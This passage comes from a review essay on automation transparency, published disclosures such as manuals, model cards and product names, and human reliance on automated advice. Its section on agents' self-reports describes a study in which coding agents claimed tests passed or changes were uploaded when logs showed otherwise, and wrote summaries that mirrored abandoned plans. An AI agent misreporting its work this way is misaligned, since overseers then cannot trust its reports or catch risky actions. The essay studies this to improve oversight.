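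The more transparent display in that experiment led people to check less with the calculator, and they were no more accurate. They saved time and fees with no apparent loss of accuracy, so they may have been right to check less. But the result shows how a display can replace an independent check. If the drone's screen shows a clear path, a supervisor may stop looking at the camera picture, which is her only way to notice that the screen is wrong.

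Designers can also make people record their own answer before seeing the system's. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that this reduced over-reliance, but that people preferred and trusted designs that did not require it. A supervisor of forty drones would also struggle to find time for this step.

### When more information makes people worse

Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that a more transparent display lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity. Their participants also managed uncrewed vehicles, and the two research teams overlapped, so the difference from the 2024 result probably comes from how participants used the extra detail. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people do not always process this information well enough to check the advice. Someone who glances at a detailed rationale without examining it may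 find it reassuring.

How closely people study a transparency display seems to depend on how reliable they expect the system to be. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned how reliable the advice would be before each block of trials. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. This is discouraging for deployed systems, which usually have to be reliable before release. A supervisor whose drone succeeds on 99% of drops in clear weather has much less reason to study its display than a student whose automated adviser is wrong on a quarter of missions.

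Reliance also depends on how much effort checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a drone's screen could outline each wire that the software has detected in the camera picture. A supervisor who saw a wire without an outline would know at once that the software had missed it. A table of the sensor readings behind the chosen path would contain more information, but she could hardly use it to find the missed wire.

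Tatasciore's fuller display fell in between. Participants had to compare symbols on the map with symbols on three charts to find an overlooked condition, and compare numbers to find a miscalculated one. That may explain why they caught so few extra errors even though the display exposed them.

In the five early experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, information about the system's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some of them, adding further levels of detail made it worse. In one of the five, Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but not when the display also included uncertainty. They also found that reasoning raised trust and added uncertainty did not, whereas Mercado and colleagues found that people's stated trust rose only when the display included uncertainty.

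### Ship navigators

Most of these participants were students or other novices, who may read displays differently from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues therefore tested 34 nautical navigators, who interpreted information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and grounding. The doctoral thesis that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload, and presents the results as support for transparency.

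The display was carefully designed, drawing on interviews with 11 navigators and workshops with five. The navigators' task in the experiment was to interpret the display, so the results give more evidence about their understanding than about whether they would have overruled the ship at the right moments. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite this work as a reason to be careful with transparency when decisions are urgent.

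### Army pilots

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, recommended the opposite, that Army aircraft should show pilots less by default. They tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, on four simultaneous desktop tasks: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. When the estimated workload rose too high, the automation either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand one over. Unlike the opaque display, the transparent display had a panel showing the estimated workload and the levels that triggered the automation.

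According to their summary, the extra panel increased workload, made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring, and reduced their understanding and anticipation of events. The averages in their own results mostly point the other way. These figures combine forced and voluntary handovers:

| | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
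| Anticipation score (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Understanding score (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

Only the understanding score supports the summary. A sign error may explain the contradiction. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, which turned the multitasking figures into −0.63 and −0.80. The transparent display has the lower figure, −0.80, which means less workload, but the summary reports more. The error could instead be in the table. Until someone resolves this, the study is a weak reason to hide information from pilots.

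The anticipation score also needs careful interpretation, because one of its questions was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which is very different from anticipating a collision.

The study's results on handovers are more consistent. Pilots who could accept or decline a handover were better at recalling which tasks the automation had performed, as one would expect if they had made the decision themselves. They also spent less time looking at fuel management while the automation handled it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust, but it could equally reflect complacency, because they had set the automation to score only about 80% on that task and did not measure whether pilots looked away at the right times. Transparency had no statistically significant effect on trust.

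### Explanations in conversation

Language models allow an operator to question a system instead of reading its charts. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a chat interface, a dashboard that used the same analyses, and no explanation. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning, though not necessarily with drones. Each reviewed 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right on 14 and wrong on six, and the researchers included both high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct verdicts so that its stated confidence would not reveal whether it was right.

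| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched to the software's answer when only the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have been right on 70% of alerts. The explanations raised people's accuracy from well below that level to just above it.

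If each decision was to accept or reject a verdict, the averages imply that the dashboard raised the share of correct verdicts that participants accepted from about 76% to 93%, while the share of wrong verdicts they rejected stayed at about 30%. With the chat interface, they also accepted about 93% of correct verdicts but rejected about 20% of wrong ones. In the 2024 experiment, more information likewise reduced students' under-reliance but not their over-reliance.

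The last row of the table looks worse than these rates suggest, but there were only six wrong verdicts, so each participant's figure rests on a few cases and the averages are noisy. With 19 people in each group, the gap between 29% and 11% could be due to chance, so the study does not establish that chat is worse than a dashboard.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the software's verdicts easier to accept and its uncertainty less noticeable. They propose interfaces that make people verify the evidence. Asking people for their own answer first would probably not be enough, because the participants had already done this before using the interface and often abandoned their answer when it was right. The chat interface ran on a Llama 3.1 model from 2024. A newer model might explain uncertainty better, but might also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

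### Why the reviews disagree

The thesis on ship navigation includes a systematic review, first published in 2022, of 17 experiments. The reviewers described the direction of the results without combining them statistically. They found a generally favourable trend for situation awareness and performance, though results varied by task and type of system.

In a larger analysis, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) also found benefits. According to Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, they drew on 81 studies and covered performance, workload, trust and situation awareness.

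Rajabiyazdi was more selective in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. She found 46 eligible randomised experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, but the displays they tested showed such different information that she doubted whether the experiments were comparable. In one analysis she pooled ten studies that tested the effect of adding a single type of information to a display. She could not conclude from them that transparency improves performance on average.

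Transparency may still have an average benefit. Suppose that it improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average across experiments, but that results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. A meta-analysis of ten experiments would give a 95% interval of about −0.07 to 0.67, which includes zero, while one of 81 would give about 0.17 to 0.43. Both would be sound analyses of the same underlying effect. If the variation came from real differences between displays, about three displays in ten would make performance worse. A favourable average would therefore give a maker little assurance that the particular display it is about to install will help.

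The reviews also differ in what they compared. Adding one type of information may have less effect than a complete redesign, such as the fuller display in the 2024 experiment. Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete reporting among the limits of her work and had not yet assessed publication bias. If researchers publish favourable results more readily than disappointing ones, all of these reviews will overstate the benefits of transparency.

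In her own experiment, one of the disappointing ones, she and her colleagues asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine-learning aid. The aid showed its reasoning as a chart of the factors behind its answer, a set of decision rules, or both. They found no evidence that showing the reasoning improved reliance, trust, performance or workload, although 24 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

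A larger average would not show whether a display reduces over-reliance, because overall performance combines both kinds of error. The 2024 experiment improved overall performance, but its participants caught almost no additional wrong advice. A maker can test its own display by planting errors in a simulator, at close to the rate operators will meet in service, and counting how many the operators catch. Some of the planted errors should be ones the display fails to show, because a wire that the system misses in service will not appear on the screen.

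## Whether published disclosures and self-reports change how systems are used

A drone's manual can warn the supervisor about thin wires that the drone's camera may miss and its screen may therefore not show. Makers publish manuals, labels, model cards and safety reports separately from any particular flight or task. These disclosure documents can cover weaknesses that a system cannot detect while it runs. But the reader has to remember the information, perhaps months later, and recognise when it applies.

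Each kind of document could change a different decision:

| Document | Main readers | A decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or warning | Operators and passengers | Whether to fly a drop by hand because there are thin wires nearby |
| Label or product name | Buyers | Which car to buy and what to expect of it |
| Model card | Developers | Which AI model to build into a product, and for which tasks |
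| Safety report | Regulators, insurers and the public | Whether to allow, insure or use a service, and on what terms |

A model card is a short description of how developers trained and tested an AI model, what it is for and where it falls short.

### Telling people how often a system is right

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to use facts such as age, education and job to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The other four saw suggestions from an AI program that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Of these four, one group saw only the suggestions, and another was also told beforehand that the program was right 80% of the time. A third also saw the program's confidence in each suggestion. The last also saw how accurate the program had been for similar people, which showed its strengths and weaknesses case by case.

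The odds in this table are relative to the group that saw only suggestions:

| | Correct decisions | Odds of accepting right advice | Odds of accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| Suggestions only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Told "80% accurate" beforehand | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| Confidence in each case | 82.5% | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.23 | 0.82 |

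If someone would otherwise accept 90% of correct suggestions, multiplying the odds by 2.23 raises that to about 95%. None of the differences in accepting incorrect suggestions was statistically significant. Only the last two groups made significantly more correct decisions than people working alone. Anyone could have scored 80% by accepting every suggestion.

The group that learned the 80% figure in advance most resembles people who have read a manual. They accepted more suggestions overall but were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. Like the drone's average success rate, the figure gave them no way to identify the cases where the program would fail.

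The case-by-case information helped people accept right advice, but its effect on wrong advice depended on whether the information was accurate. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the information was misleadingly favourable for half of the program's mistakes. The accuracy figure for similar people cut the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 45% when it was rightly low, and raised them by about 88% when it was misleadingly high. Similarly, a manual that warns about thin wires but omits wires seen against the sun could make supervisors more careful around the first hazard and less careful around the second.

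At the end, participants also rated from 0 to 100 how much they had trusted the AI to give useful suggestions, but these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. From this survey alone, disclosure would have appeared to have no effect.

### Telling people what a system gets wrong

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied a program that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. They divided a representative sample of 418 British adults into five groups and introduced the program to each group differently. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the program's prediction a lot. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for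 trust and trustworthiness, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

People who had learned about the limitation trusted the predictions more than people who had seen no examples, with average ratings of about 73 and 67 out of 100. People who saw the same two examples without the limitation gave an average of about 71, which was not significantly different from 73. The examples may therefore have caused most of the increase, rather than the program seeming more honest because it admitted a weakness. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference between the no-example and limitation groups disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' general readiness to trust and other background factors.

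It's also unclear whether the higher ratings were better calibrated. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the program's performance, and calibration differed significantly between these two groups on only three. They call the effect reliable in their abstract but inconsistent in their discussion. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses.

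The study did not measure reliance, since nobody had to accept or reject a diagnosis. A stronger test would include clear and blurred photographs and ask people what they would do about each one. If the disclosure worked, people who had received it would rely on the program less for the blurred photographs and about as much as before for the clear ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured 400 people's reliance on a language model's advice as they answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a fixed disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. Others saw it with uncertain words highlighted, or saw advice that left them to work out the answer themselves.

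The interventions reduced over-reliance, but generally by making people rely less on good advice too. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. It may have worked there because people could check the reasoning, whereas they couldn't verify a number from a photograph of a jar. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that information helps most when checking is easy.

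Each participant saw advice only four times, too few to show how people respond once a warning becomes familiar. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that users can become desensitised to repeated disclaimers and suggests varying their colour with the seriousness of the warning. A disclaimer that appears on every answer does not help users tell which answers are wrong.

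Self-reports are a poor measure of whether a warning affected people. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people, who read short passages about finance, medicine and AI and rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Ratings averaged between 3.23 and 3.40 for passages with a disclaimer, depending on where it appeared, and 3.12 for passages without one. Respondents apparently reported being influenced by a disclaimer they had not seen. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence, but a single comment can show only that this reaction is possible.

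### When a product's name contradicts its manual

Many people learn a product's name but never read its manual. For *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 American drivers in 2018 and asked what they thought was safe to do while a partial automation system was running. Each driver heard the names of two systems, chosen at random from five, but not their manufacturers.

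Of the people asked about Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise", according to InsideEVs' article *IIHS*. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 6% thought it would be safe to nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems. With roughly 800 people asked about each name, chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist.

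Tesla had told owners in its manual that the steering function was "hands-on". IIHS's president said this message had clearly not reached everybody, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019). But most people in the survey's national sample would have had no reason to read a Tesla manual, so their answers are little evidence of whether owners read and remember it. Respondents may also have heard of Autopilot from the news, in which case their answers reflected its reputation as well as its name. The survey also measured beliefs rather than driving. IIHS cites fatal crashes in which Tesla drivers' hands were not on the wheel, but those crashes do not establish that the name was responsible.

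In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, after a judge had found the marketing deceptive, the department threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there, and the department dropped the threat in February 2026. Changing a name could affect what buyers expect even if they never read a warning, but owners who learned the old name may keep their old expectations. Repeating the 2018 survey with new buyers and existing owners would show how much the change has helped each group.

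### What developers put in model cards

Model cards have a more expert audience, often developers who need to check that a product will comply with laws and standards (Puhlfürß, 2025, *Model Cards Revisited*). A card can help them avoid an unsuitable model only if it describes where the model fails, and many don't. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section.

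Cards for popular models may have improved since then. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, but the sample is small and this category is broader than limitations alone. Puhlfürß's review, which included ten actual cards, found that developers focus on what a model can do and how reliably it does it, and neglect matters such as explainability and users' autonomy.

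Liang and colleagues also ran one of the few field experiments on the effects of disclosure documents. In November 2022 they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They added the cards in two batches and compared downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for the 16 models in the second batch (95% interval 11% to 48%), with no significant change in the comparison group. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

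Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain why the batches differed. The result is at best weak evidence that model cards increase downloads.

To measure whether model cards change how models are used, researchers would have to find out what people built with each model and whether they stayed within its stated limits. An increase in downloads would not show that developers were using the models better. If a card lists medical diagnosis as an unsuitable use, a hospital's developers who need a diagnostic model should choose another one, so an effective card can reduce downloads.

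### The missing field studies

Almost no field studies appear to have tracked how operators behave after a model card or safety report is published. The nearest example is the experiment on Hugging Face, which measured downloads but not later use. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), a study of dataset cards, offered only a model's prediction that removing usage instructions would slightly lower downloads, and recommended a randomised trial.

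It is hard to tell whether disclosures change how people use a system, partly because companies rarely have records that connect what users read to what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation logs show what a user types next but little of what they decide later. A user who reads a warning, says nothing and checks the answer elsewhere looks the same in the log as one who ignores it.

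Drone operators would be easier to study because the company records what they do. A maker could add a page about thin wires to the manual at half of its control centres, chosen at random, and compare how often supervisors in the two groups hold take-offs. If the page worked as intended, supervisors who received it would hold more take-offs near thin wires but no more elsewhere. An increase everywhere would mean the page had made them more cautious in general, as the disclaimers did in the laboratory. Repeating the comparison after six months would show whether supervisors still remembered the page.

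### Reports that agents write about their own work

A software agent that finishes a task usually writes a summary of what it did. Unlike a manual, the summary describes a particular job, but it comes from the same model that did the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 actions. Separate software had recorded every tool call in those logs.

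On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the actions in its session. The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to infer which types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files, editing them or running commands. Its answers averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. The researchers did not test human readers.

Both figures depend heavily on the length of the session and the report. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of the actions, even if one claim described several, such as "edited twelve files". The reconstruction score has a similar limit. Someone who inferred only six of the 59 actions, all correctly, would score 2 × 6/(6 + 59), or 0.18. The low numbers are therefore compatible with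 accurate, sensible summaries, since an operator would gain little from a report that listed every file the agent had opened.

The share of actions a report covers matters less than whether it includes the ones an operator would have wanted to stop. About 0.3% of the logged actions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. Covering 9% of actions overall might be enough if the reports mentioned nearly all of these commands, but if they mentioned only 9% of them, an operator who relied on the reports would miss most of the dangerous steps.

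The claims can also be wrong. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files. In another it claimed to have uploaded its changes when it had not. A person who checked 99 claims found support in the log for only 36. Simple text matching had failed to settle these claims, so the error rate for all claims is probably lower. The language model had accepted 66 of the same 99, which is a reason not to leave this checking to a model alone.

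Agents often departed from their plans, abandoning on average 28% of their planned steps. The further a session departed from its plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. An operator who approves a plan and later finds that the report matches it may therefore feel reassured when she should look more closely. The researchers could not tell why this happens, and they do not claim that the agents meant to mislead.

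An operator can use these reports to calibrate her trust in results she checks herself. If she runs the tests after each task, she will learn how often "all tests pass" is true. She can't learn much about how the agent did the work, such as whether it nearly deleted the wrong folder. She also can't identify a bad session by how much its report leaves out. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions.

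Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks correctly and claims success on all of those, but also on half of its failures. A claim of success raises the probability that the work is right from 90% to only 94.7% (0.90/0.95). With the costs in the earlier drone example, that is just short of the 95.2% needed before relying on the agent's work. If the screen displayed a claim of success only when the log contained a passing test run, and only one failure in 20 met that condition, the probability would be 99.4%.

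Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly recommend showing reports beside the plan and the log, and marking any claimed result that no recorded action had verified. Giving people the log may not be enough. They cite three user studies in which an interface designed to help people find an agent's errors raised users' confidence more than their accuracy. They also cite interviews in which 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb.

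### Disclosure through regulators, insurers and auditors

Published documents could change how supervisors use a drone even if no supervisor reads them. If a maker's safety report showed that take-offs near wires often fail, a regulator could restrict them, as in the earlier example. An insurer that has to pay for damaged roofs could refuse to cover such take-offs, and an auditor could ask what the maker had done about the failures. Insurers and regulators can also account for the neighbour's losses, which even a perfectly calibrated supervisor might ignore.

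There is some evidence that regulators can change how systems are marketed and used without users having to read manuals or recall filings. Tesla changed its marketing because a regulator objected, and California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips changed where its cars drove. In both cases the regulator could impose a penalty or restriction. A model card on a public website can't be enforced this way unless a customer or regulator makes its contents a condition of use.

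The Waymo school-bus case is weaker evidence that disclosures themselves change how systems are used. A television report alerted the federal regulator, and Waymo filed the recall only after it had updated its cars. Insurers can also learn of losses from their own claims records, whether or not a maker publicises them.

Intermediaries therefore seem most effective when they can demand information or collect their own. Voluntary documents can help them decide what to ask, but these documents help an auditor very little when they omit the limitations section. The evidence comes from individual cases, and no study cited here compares similar fleets with and without a published safety report, so the effect of the documents themselves is unknown.

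Even a well-informed regulator can only set general limits. It can ban take-offs within five metres of a known wire, but the supervisor still has to decide what to do when fog thickens over a garden with unmapped wires.
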